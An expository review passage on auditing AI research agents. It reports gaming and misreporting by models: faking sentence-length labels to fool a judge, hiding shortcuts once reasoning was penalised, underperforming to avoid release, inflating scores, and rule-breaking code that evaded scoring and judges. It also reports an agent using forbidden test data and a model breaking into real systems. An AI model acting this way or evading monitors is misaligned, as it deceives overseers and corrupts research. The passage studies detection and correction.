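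One reader objected that the answer to a direct question is the weakest evidence a long run can provide. A model's reply depends both on what it has been doing and on what it predicts the questioner wants to hear. One check-in question asked whether the agent would behave differently without the competition, which may have suggested the expected answer. The reader recommended relying instead on the several hundred submissions and looking for conflicts with what the agent said.

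The objection is strongest for questions about motives. Someone can check the log to confirm that an agent skipped an experiment, but not that it did so because it wanted to finish early. Agents told Greenblatt that they had been looking for an excuse to stop, but he doubted that this was worth much more than another model's reading of the transcript. The Arcadia researchers also warn that an agent can lie in a check-in. But they used the answers mainly to find parts of the record worth reading, and a series of near-identical submissions is evidence regardless of what the agent says about it. The greater risk is that they would overlook an agent that gamed the score but described its goals respectably.

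### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make admissions more reliable by training for them separately. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers a user, a further message asks it for a "confession", which must list every instruction the answer should have followed, including implied ones, and say whether the answer followed each one. The model also has to list anything it was unsure about and any difficult judgement calls.

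During training, the main answer earns a reward for correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities. A separate judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the main answer's reward. A model that cheats on a programming test and then admits it can therefore keep the reward for passing and earn another for the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in.

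A model might learn to fool the confession judge too, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance. A model that maximises its reward will use the trick. In its confession, it can then deny the trick or show how it worked. Even if the judge believes false denials half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time. The judge should be able to do that easily, because it only has to verify the specific trick that the model points out.

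OpenAI tested this by training the model with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its length, and the judge increasingly failed to notice the violations. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate as training continued, and eventually the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

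Across a set of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it left unconfessed was higher. That share would be about one in eleven if the model broke instructions half the time, and nearly half if it broke them a tenth of the time.

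OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confession training therefore mainly addresses a model's unwillingness to admit mistakes it knows about. An agent that believed a refusal was a truthful answer could write an honest confession about the chatbot paper without mentioning refusals.

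In January 2026 Barak and colleagues published a comparison of a model's confessions before and after a slightly improved version of the training. Training made the model more likely to say clearly that it had failed an instruction, rather than say it wasn't sure, when it had behaved badly. It made little difference when the model had behaved well, since the model rarely confessed to things it hadn't done. Results got worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to do badly on purpose because a high score would stop its developers from releasing it. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why.

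They also tested whether a confession gave a monitor more information than the model's written reasoning. In many cases it gave less, although some tests checked whether a hint had influenced an answer, which is not misconduct and is not what confessions are for. Barak and colleagues think confessions and written reasoning complement each other. A confession can work even when a model writes no reasoning, but it may cover only the questions someone thought to ask. They hope a model confessing in the same session can draw on internal activity that an outside monitor can't access. That advantage would have to outweigh the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own work in the conversation that produced it.

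The experiment was small, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept. It also tested single answers more than long research projects. Judging whether an abstract overstates a result is harder than checking whether a sentence has 12 words, and a judge that can't detect the overstatement may reward a confident denial as readily as an admission.

### A penalty that made a model less open

Confession training tries to avoid penalizing a model for what it admits. Google once did something like the opposite by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not produce any model that Google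 released.

During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly thought the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46.

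In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. The penalty on the reasoning therefore probably caused the change, though the evidence comes from only two runs. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The result is also relevant to Anthropic's August study, where the monitors depended on agents that still revealed their plans to cheat.

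### The cost of admitting a mistake

Scientists also hold back admissions that could harm them. Many who answered Rohrer and colleagues' anonymous survey admitted to doubts they had never made public, in some cases because they feared for their reputation. Like a confession channel, an anonymous survey lets people answer honestly without harm to themselves.

A scientist considering a retraction thinks about what colleagues will say afterward, whereas an agent's reluctance to admit errors, if Greenblatt is right, is a habit left over from training. An agent working for a customer usually has no reward left to lose, so promising that nobody will hold an admission against it may achieve less than the same promise would with a person. But a developer can design training so that admissions aren't penalized, while no journal can guarantee that an author's colleagues will overlook a retraction.

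That arrangement is easy to undermine. OpenAI wants to use confessions to diagnose problems during training. If its developers kept changing the training until the confessions contained fewer admissions, the model might cheat less, or it might only admit less, as in Google's run. To tell which, they would need a separate measure of cheating, as Google had in the features of the solutions.

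## Separate auditors that can trace each claim to its evidence

Questioning an agent works only if someone asks the right question and the agent answers it honestly. A separate auditor can instead compare the agent's report with the record of its work. How many errors this comparison finds depends partly on the auditor and partly on how easily it can find the evidence for each claim.

### Altered claims in three research records

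Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (*DiscoveryAgent*, 2026) tested how much the record matters. Their system, DiscoveryAgent, carries out long data-analysis projects, with or without a scientist choosing the hypotheses. They compared its records with those of two other systems that had done the same task, classifying stars whose brightness varies. One was Kosmos, an "AI scientist" which, according to *Kosmos* (2025), alternates data analysis and literature search for up to 12 hours. The other was an ordinary coding agent that they repeatedly prompted to continue.

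The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and had Claude models alter 25 of them to make the results look better. An alteration might inflate a number, delete a caveat or describe a check that never happened. They did this five times per system, with a different selection of claims each time. An auditor then received the claims and the research record, and labelled each claim supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The auditors were three OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker Terra and Luna.

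Queen and colleagues scored the auditors with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged claims that really were altered) with recall (the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 25 of 50 claims have been altered, and an auditor flags 20 claims, 18 of them correctly. Its precision is 90% (18/20), its recall is 72% (18/25) and its F1 is 0.80. Flagging all 50 claims would give an F1 of 0.67, so only a score well above that is impressive. On DiscoveryAgent's records, Sol averaged 0.965, about the same as an auditor that missed one altered claim and wrongly flagged one honest claim (0.96).

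Sol scored lower on the records of Kosmos and the coding agent, and the weaker auditors lost more accuracy on those records than on DiscoveryAgent's. The evidence was usually there but hard to find. In Kosmos's record, one altered claim raised the share of stars with measurements through one colour filter from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true figure was in a separate file that the relevant summary pointed to. Another altered claim lowered the rate at which the classifier confused two rare types of star from 43% to 34%. Five of nine auditors caught it. The correct figure was in the output of a notebook (a file that mixes code with its results) but not in the main results table.

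For the coding agent, all three auditors missed the deletion of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. Reusing data this way tends to make a model look better than it is. The evidence of the reuse was scattered across separate experiments.

When Sol had only the altered claims and no record, its F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. At 0.268, it could have caught at most about eight of the 25 altered claims. A well-made false claim is usually consistent with the rest of the report, so an auditor without the record has little to check it against.

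Queen and colleagues built both DiscoveryAgent and the test, and the altered claims differed between systems. To check whether DiscoveryAgent's altered claims were just easier to find, they had AI graders rate the difficulty of each one without knowing which system it came from. Among altered claims of similar difficulty, auditors still found more of those in DiscoveryAgent's reports than in the other systems' reports.

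The test is also less realistic because half of the claims were false. Suppose an auditor catches 96% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of true ones. In a report with 50 claims, two of them false, it will flag about two false claims and about two true ones. Half of its flags are then wrong, although its accuracy on each kind of claim hasn't changed. An agent that accepts every flag would retract as many true claims as false ones.

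### How a record links a claim to its evidence

DiscoveryAgent splits a project into rounds, each testing one hypothesis, and splits each round into queries, which are single requests from a coordinating agent to a subagent. After every query, it saves the coordinating agent's conversation, the intermediate results, the report so far and the settings, along with a human-readable version. It stores the code, data and figures in Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, and labels each version with its round and query. An auditor can therefore find the query that produced a number and open the code as it was then.

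In the test, the auditors could read and search these files but not change them. A second kind of audit agent can also rerun an analysis or try a new one. It works in a separate folder, so nobody can confuse its code with the original.

DiscoveryAgent's auditor still has to work out which result supports which sentence. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that research agents should record that link themselves. Existing provenance standards describe which program ran on which data. This helps someone repeat the work, but it doesn't show why a claim is supposed to follow from it. Rasheed and colleagues propose judging systems by four measures:

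- how many claims have recorded evidence (provenance coverage)
- whether that evidence really supports them (provenance soundness)
- whether the record shows evidence that conflicts with them (contradiction transparency)
- how much work it takes to check them (audit effort)

Rasheed and colleagues argue for this standard but don't test whether it reduces errors. One of their examples shows why a log of actions may not be enough. An early system called The AI Scientist was trying to reduce the resources needed to train a model without making the model less accurate. Its new method raised accuracy but used more resources, and its paper still presented this as improved efficiency. A reviewer that only checked whether the text matched the results would find the accuracy figures correct. To find the problem, it would have to compare the results with the original goal. Rasheed and colleagues therefore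 want agents to store goals and requirements in a form that software can check throughout the project, since an agent may lose track of instructions it read many hours earlier.

Google's ScientistOne links each claim to its evidence as it writes (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, *ScientistOne*, 2026). It first drafts an outline that tags every factual claim with its source, such as a line in the experiment log or a bibliography entry. A program checks that the source exists and that the headline score is right. A language model then looks for contradictions and exaggeration, and the system rewrites or drops the claims that fail.

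After ScientistOne writes the full paper, a "Claim Verifier" checks it again, because rewording can introduce new errors. The verifier compares numbers with the log and uses a language model to check whether a cited paper's abstract supports the sentence that cites it. The system then removes the tags, so a reader who wants to follow them needs the working files as well as the paper.

The program that checks numbers against the log matched 627 of the 639 numbers it checked across 15 papers. Meng and colleagues inspected the other 12 and found at most four real errors. In one false alarm, the program had treated "80GB", the memory of a graphics processor, as an experimental result. So at least two-thirds of the program's flags were wrong, although it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the numbers.

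A number in a sentence counts as a match if it is within 5% of a number in the cited log line, so it can pass even when that line describes a different experiment. Mix-ups of that kind made up most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in the papers from the open research questions.

*EviGraph* (2026) describes a system that also looks for broken links between claims and evidence, and repairs them during the research, when an agent can still run a missing experiment.

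### Seventy-five papers from five systems

Meng and colleagues also audited finished papers by ScientistOne and four other research systems. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as reducing the cost of sending data between cloud servers. All five systems used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers reran the submitted code to see whether it reproduced the paper's score, looked up every reference in academic databases, and had language models judge whether the code matched the method described in the paper and followed the task's rules.

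| System | Scores reproduced | References that don't exist | Methods that match the code | Papers whose code broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

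The score column leaves out one problem whose scores depend on computer speed. The last two columns are a poor guide to AI Scientist-v2's quality, because most of its violations came from how the researchers adapted it to these tasks.

Many of the failures came from how a system passed information between its parts. AutoResearchClaw's writing agent received no information about how the code worked and made up methods from the experiment's descriptions. One of its papers reported a score 3% off the true one but described an algorithm that the code didn't contain. AI Scientist-v2's writing agent received the results of every stage of the research and sometimes picked a score from a different version of the program. One paper reported 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote references from the model's memory, while ScientistOne retrieved each one from a database.

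Nine of the wrong scores were within 5% of the rerun score, a difference that ordinary variation between runs could explain. But all nine errors made the result look better, which would rarely happen by chance alone.

ScientistOne's one mismatch shows that tags don't prevent invention. Its paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed set of routing rules that used no language model. The built-in Claim Verifier missed this, possibly because it checks descriptions of methods by comparing their wording with the experiment log. A later audit caught the error by having a model read the paper and the code side by side. Both checks relied on Google's own models, so a fresh look at better evidence was enough to catch the error.

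The same phrase, "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", then appeared in Google's announcement, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026). The announcement gives it as an example of how the competing systems misdescribed simple code, although the full paper attributes it to ScientistOne. The full paper also states that all the systems matched or beat the human expert on all five problems, but its results table shows three of the competitors doing worse than the human on the cloud-cost problem. Neither mistake affects the audit's main results. The four checks would miss mistakes like these because they don't test whether a paper's conclusions follow from its results. Meng and colleagues list this as an open problem.

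### Human reviewers with an audit agent

A person can also use an audit agent to search the record. Queen and colleagues gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour to review a paper containing 36 deliberate errors. Four had the paper and the code, and were not allowed to use AI. The other four also had DiscoveryAgent's records and an audit agent they could question about those records.

| Average per reviewer | Paper and code only | With records and audit agent |
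|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Deliberate errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The difference is large, but the groups were tiny, and the study can't separate the benefit of the records from the benefit of having any AI help. On average, people in the better group still found only about a tenth of the planted errors. Some of the other problems they reported may have been real faults in the paper, but the researchers counted only the errors they had planted.

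In one session, the audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency, but the reviewer disagreed and pointed to a figure. The agent recognised that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew the accusation. This looks like a proper correction of a false alarm, because the reviewer gave evidence as well as an objection.

A good record also helps with the last step of a correction, which is changing the work that relied on the error. An audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data for a protein-prediction task, against instructions, and identified the round in which it happened. The researchers restored the project to its state at the end of the fifth round, blocked the source of the data and reran the later work. With only the final report, they would have had trouble telling which results to throw away.

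### Checking papers without the original records

Auditors of published research usually have much less to work with. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collects 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. No model tested on them scored above about 21%. This benchmark covers different papers and errors from the policy-paper benchmark on which a newer model achieved 99% recall, so the gap between the two scores isn't a direct measure of progress.

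*To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for objective mistakes in papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. The checker proposed a correct fix for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. For the rest, someone still had to work out what the paper should have said. Automatic checking is appealing because there are so many papers to check. Submissions to one conference, ICLR, rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. But each false alarm takes up an author's or editor's time, and a checker that reads thousands of papers can raise many false alarms.

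A model that checks somebody else's paper avoids the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found when models rated their own work in the same conversation. But it loses the logs that an agent has when it reviews itself, and Sol's scores without the records suggest that this loss can be severe. A separate auditor with the full record should have both advantages, but nobody in these studies gave the same record to the agent that did the work and to an outside auditor, so the size of each advantage is unknown.

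The record can also mislead an auditor. In the test with altered claims, the records were accurate and only the claims were false. DiscoveryAgent's records include the agents' reasoning, and in a real case that reasoning may contain a persuasive excuse for the error, like the one that misled Anthropic's monitor.

### Errors that pass an audit

An agent can accurately report a badly designed experiment. For example, the numbers in the invented chatbot paper would match the logs. Sometimes even the raw data are wrong, as in Strand's listening experiment.

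Audits can still expose some design faults if the auditor has the right knowledge. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent tried to identify families of related genes by the first letters of their names. It put every gene starting with "CD" in one family, which makes no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion. The researchers found this in a later audit. They also used audit agents to repeat an analysis that had linked a group of immune genes to several kinds of drug target. The links weakened when the new analysis accounted for how much scientists already knew about each gene, and only the link to small-molecule drug targets held up. Confirming that the report matched the record would not have been enough in either case.

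An auditor may also share the agent's mistake. One of Google's tasks was to arrange a table so that a language model could process it more cheaply. Three systems each produced a paper whose code broke the rules by changing the order of the columns from one block of rows to the next and then relabelling them, which the scoring program did not detect. Five sessions of Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each paper's code, and a paper counted as breaking the rules only if at least three sessions flagged it. The audit caught AI-Researcher's violation, but only two sessions flagged DeepScientist's and only one flagged ScientistOne's. Meng and colleagues disclose this, but their results still report zero violations for ScientistOne.

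Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the code, so the judges may have shared its standard for what was acceptable. Or the trick may be hard to spot. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to give the same code to judge models from another company, as Queen and colleagues did when they used OpenAI models to find alterations made by Claude.

Requiring a majority also made the cheating easier to miss. If each judge has an independent 30% chance of spotting a violation, at least three out of five will flag it only 16% of the time, while at least one will flag it 83% of the time. Acting on a single flag would have caught all three papers, with more false alarms to investigate. But copies of one model are unlikely to be independent. If they all classify the trick as legitimate, adding more copies won't help, and a company that counts their agreement as separate evidence of safety will be too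 confident.

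## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts and their corrections

A mathematical proof contains the evidence for its own claim, so anyone with the expertise can check it line by line, without the logs needed to audit an experiment. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on GitHub. They reported solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later.

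According to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the papers, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". An unformalized result has no version that a computer can check.

### The sign error

OpenAI traced all three withdrawals to one sign error, a plus that should have been a minus or the reverse. One manuscript applied a theorem that holds only when a certain quantity is zero. The model wrote that the parts of this quantity cancel, but with the correct signs they do not, in the same way that 3 − 3 is zero but 3 + 3 is 6. The theorem therefore does not apply, and everything the manuscript derives from it is unsupported, even if every other line is right.

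Two more manuscripts relied on a construction that the error invalidated, so OpenAI withdrew them too. The claimed results may still be true, but the withdrawn manuscripts no longer give a reason to believe them.

One of the three manuscripts is about "Weil classes" on certain eight-dimensional geometric objects, a special case of the Hodge conjecture. It is dated 18 September, 18 days before the release. If anyone at OpenAI reviewed it in that time, with or without the model's help, the review did not stop its publication.

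OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), the Chinese financial site 金融界's AI-written summary of other reports. Some changes fixed the mathematics by repairing proofs or correcting statements, while others clarified assumptions and links between papers or replaced an outdated citation.

### Who found it

It is unclear whether the model, OpenAI's staff or an outside mathematician found the sign error. The error lasted less than a day in public, after at least 18 days in private if the faulty paper is as old as the one on Weil classes. That timing fits discovery by an outside reader, but it also fits an internal check that was still under way at the release. OpenAI was still formalizing proofs and promised to post more of them, and anyone who tried to formalize the faulty argument would have run into the error.

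Outside experts had a clearer role in an earlier case. In February 2026 OpenAI published its attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions written by leading mathematicians. dig.watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, the company thought at least five attempts were probably correct, but that one it had been confident about was wrong. OpenAI had used exchanges between an internal model and ChatGPT partly to verify the work, but had still been confident in the incorrect attempt.

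### How Lean checks a proof

Many of the October manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant for writing exact definitions, statements and proofs (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). Lean has a large library of mathematics, Mathlib, whose proofs it has already checked.

To formalize a result in Lean, a person or a model first defines every object that Mathlib doesn't already define, then states the theorem and writes a proof in which each step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks every step. If the proof uses a theorem that requires some quantity to be zero, it must also prove that the quantity is zero. An author who has a sign wrong can't do that, so Lean would very probably have exposed the error in the withdrawn manuscript.

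About 45% of the 722 papers had some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. This is weak evidence that Lean works, because about 55% of the papers had no Lean code and all three withdrawals came from a single error. The 14 revised papers don't settle the matter either, because it is unclear how many of them had Lean code. A better reason to trust Lean is that it checks each step.

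OpenAI had been more thorough in August. For its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized all ten arguments. In October the company released many more results without waiting for all the formal proofs.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean, like any proof checker, can't check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. Buzzard gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If someone writes this in Lean using its "natural numbers", which include zero, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

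Lean would accept that statement as meaningful but reject any proof of it, so the mistake would be discovered. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If the formal statement covered only values of n that are multiples of four, Lean would accept a proof based on an argument Fermat knew. That proof would be correct but would establish only a special case of the theorem in the title.

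Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in the October release, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, without restrictions that would make it easier. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper instead of the conjecture, though Buzzard considers that result impressive. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) suggested that the code for a paper on the "homotopy hypothesis" has the same gap.

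OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some formalizations were incomplete. Although the code contains no errors, a reader who sees a Lean label beside a paper's title could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem, and so overestimate the evidence for it.

Checking that a formal statement is right can take a lot of work. The Hodge conjecture takes over 10,000 lines of Lean just to state, because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions. The withdrawn paper on Weil classes would probably have needed many of the same definitions, which may be one reason it had no Lean code. In an AI-generated proof classifying the basic building blocks of finite groups, the relevant definitions take up around 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Google DeepMind's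 *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, similarly warns that people still need to verify whether its formal statements match the papers.

Someone also has to run the check, which can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code. He could confirm that the code compiled only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A careful reader must then check that the proof adds no convenient axioms and contains no placeholders, which Lean allows for unfinished steps. The kernel can also have bugs, and Lean's developers have had to fix one that affected its reliability. Buzzard expected the October proofs to pass the tests he recommends, but as of 12 November nobody had run them all systematically.

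OpenAI's most recent addition to the repository, on 5 December, has a much clearer account of what Lean checked. The model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere, meaning that a continuous, reversible map connects each space to the sphere. The conjecture was that some such map is always smooth in both directions, so that calculus works the same way on the space and the sphere. If one of these spaces has no such smooth map, it is called an exotic sphere, and a single exotic sphere is enough to disprove the conjecture.

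GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) compares the formal proof with the six accompanying papers. Lean accepted the proof that the conjecture is false, which uses only standard axioms and has no placeholders. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, but OpenAI states in its release note that the formal proof does not cover this and several other claims.

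The formal proof also uses a different method from the lead paper, so it settles the conjecture but does not check the paper's own argument. A sign error could remain in that argument even though its most famous conclusion is true, and the error could undermine other results that depend on the argument. Specialists have only begun to examine the papers.

### Counting the corrections

Xena still counted three withdrawals by 12 November, five weeks after the release. The 14 known revisions date from the first days, so the total for the whole period is at least 14.

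Three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4%, have been withdrawn. This counts only errors that someone found and OpenAI acted on, so it doesn't measure how many manuscripts are wrong. Nobody has published how many of them an expert has read closely. If experts had carefully checked 40 of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, chosen at random, and found one faulty argument, the best guess for all 400 would be about ten. If they had checked all 400 and found one, the total would be one. The public count would be the same in both cases. Actual readers don't choose at random, since they probably start with the most famous problems or those closest to their own work.

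The three withdrawals all came from one mistake, so they provide little evidence of how often the model makes a new one. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error had affected three papers and suspected that people would find more, 金融界 reports. Adding the 14 revisions would bring the count to 17, or 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that total would give an outdated citation the same weight as a broken proof.

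Specialist review of a random sample of the manuscripts would give a fairer estimate. For each paper, the reviewer would record whether the main theorem holds, whether the proof needs repair and how long the check took. This review matters most for the papers without Lean code. For the others, reviewers could often focus on whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

### How well the correction worked

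Once someone had noticed the sign error, OpenAI accepted that it was fatal. The agent that wrote the TabPFN paper, by contrast, kept its claim and added a caveat when its reviewer objected. Fatal errors are easier to accept in mathematics because a theorem does not apply if its condition fails, while experimenters can argue at length about whether a weakness matters.

OpenAI changed the public record within a day of the release, whereas journals often take far longer to make corrections. It attached a note to each withdrawn paper explaining the gap in the argument.

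OpenAI also corrected the two dependent papers at once, although this was an unusually easy case. OpenAI controlled all three papers, which were in the same repository, and outsiders had had less than a day to build on the results. If the error had been found a year later, other mathematicians might have used the construction in papers that OpenAI couldn't withdraw and might not know about. OpenAI's published rules for revising and citing the manuscripts could help later authors identify the version they used, but someone would still have to trace the papers that cite it.

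None of this shows that an agent audited itself. The model may have found its own error, or it may have had no part in the correction. A correction would be evidence of self-audit only if the model found the error without a hint about where to look, which is much harder than explaining an error after a mathematician has pointed it out. The record would also have to include any correct proofs that the model wrongly rejected.

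### Who should do the checking

The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians, objected to the release itself. In its *Statements* (2026), the group argued that mathematicians had not asked for the work and called the posting of over 700 files at once "a demonstration of power". It urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, republished the statement on his blog as a guest post.

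The association also accused OpenAI of ignoring an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI, which had recommended that leading AI companies not test advanced problems on internal models. In its announcement, OpenAI had described the group as a source of advice on how to share results. The company defended such testing as important for developing tools that advance mathematics and science.

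Bryna Kra of Northwestern University found the results amazing overall but the writing impossible to understand. She complained that someone must now check tens of thousands of pages without the usual peer review. Dana Moshkovitz, a theoretical computer scientist, had similar trouble with the papers on her speciality, the Unique Games Conjecture, describing incomprehensible constructions, vague steps and puzzling citations.

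Reading 20,000 pages at ten pages an hour, which is fast for difficult mathematics, would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. One person couldn't do it alone, because each subject needs its own specialists. They would have to put aside their own research, while OpenAI gets credit for the results that turn out to be correct. A correct proof can still be worth that effort, but OpenAI chose how much to publish and how readable to make it.

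An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians, tries to correct errors promptly once they are found, and withdraws papers it can't repair. They called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts. The first day's corrections support the promise to act on errors, but the spokesperson didn't say who should spend the time looking for them. OpenAI has also promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major AI results, to improve the exposition and citations in future papers, and to add more formal proofs. It had not yet given details of the funding.

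More Lean proofs would remove much of the burden. Taylor thinks current AI models already let mathematicians formalize their own papers, and provides instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading model. OpenAI could formalize more of its manuscripts before publishing them, as it did with all ten results in August. People would still have to check the formal statements and definitions, and make the proofs readable enough for other mathematicians to learn from.

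## Combining many findings into one judgement that a model is safe

A mathematician can find a fatal error in one of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts without reading the others. But a company deciding whether its next model is safe has to combine many findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the model is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that if agents do most of the underlying research, this assessment could look convincing but be badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to mislead anyone.

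### The argument

Researchers have proposed various forms of a plan in which people and many copies of the current agent study how to align the next one. The people and agents then estimate the probability that the next agent is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the probability is low enough, the company deploys the new agent, which helps assess its own successor. People do a smaller share of the work in each round.

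Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent isn't scheming. They also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next agent, since the company would then at least know that it had failed. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. The company needs an estimate that is accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers must decide what an honesty test reveals about situations they can't safely create, and how far their separate findings depend on one another.
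3. Agents that learn from flawed human judgements will reproduce the flaws, so their work will contain errors that human reviewers also miss.
4. Alignment can't rely on trial and error to expose these mistakes, as other fields do, because a company may deploy a dangerous model first.
5. Agents therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and nobody has a dependable way to train them for that.

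The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. Companies learn from the failures of current models, and several incidents in 2026 did little lasting damage. This trial and error will keep working if dangerous behaviour appears first in weak or clumsy forms, but not if a scheming model behaves well until it is capable enough to succeed. Bowkis and colleagues accept that developers can test their methods on today's models, whose misbehaviour is often easy to catch, but doubt that the results will hold for models more capable than people.

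### Why agents' errors may be harder to spot

Human alignment researchers make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to find than humans', but the evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, and under this optimisation pressure the errors that survive tend to be those that people don't notice. Greenblatt saw misleading write-ups that are consistent with this, as are the score errors in Google's audit of 75 papers that made results look better. Human researchers also want their results to look good, and neither source compares agents with them.

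The volume of research is a better-documented problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. There were too many to read quickly, so Anthropic relied on agents to search them, and in July it disclosed three incidents. The agents had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August while assembling files for METR.

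The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It was far more thorough, but Claude never saw the 98% of transcripts that the first scan did not flag. Finding four known incidents again is also weak evidence about how many unknown ones a search would miss.

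Agents' errors may also be more correlated than those of human researchers. The Gemini sessions that overlooked rule-breaking in code written by the same model are a possible but unclear example.

There is less evidence that agents make "alien" mistakes, which don't resemble human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. They also suggest that a model might recognise AI-written text from cues that no human reviewer would check, and so detect that a scenario is artificial. Both risks are plausible, but many of the faults in the 135 papers on open research questions, such as reporting a single run as the average of several, are mistakes a careless person could make.

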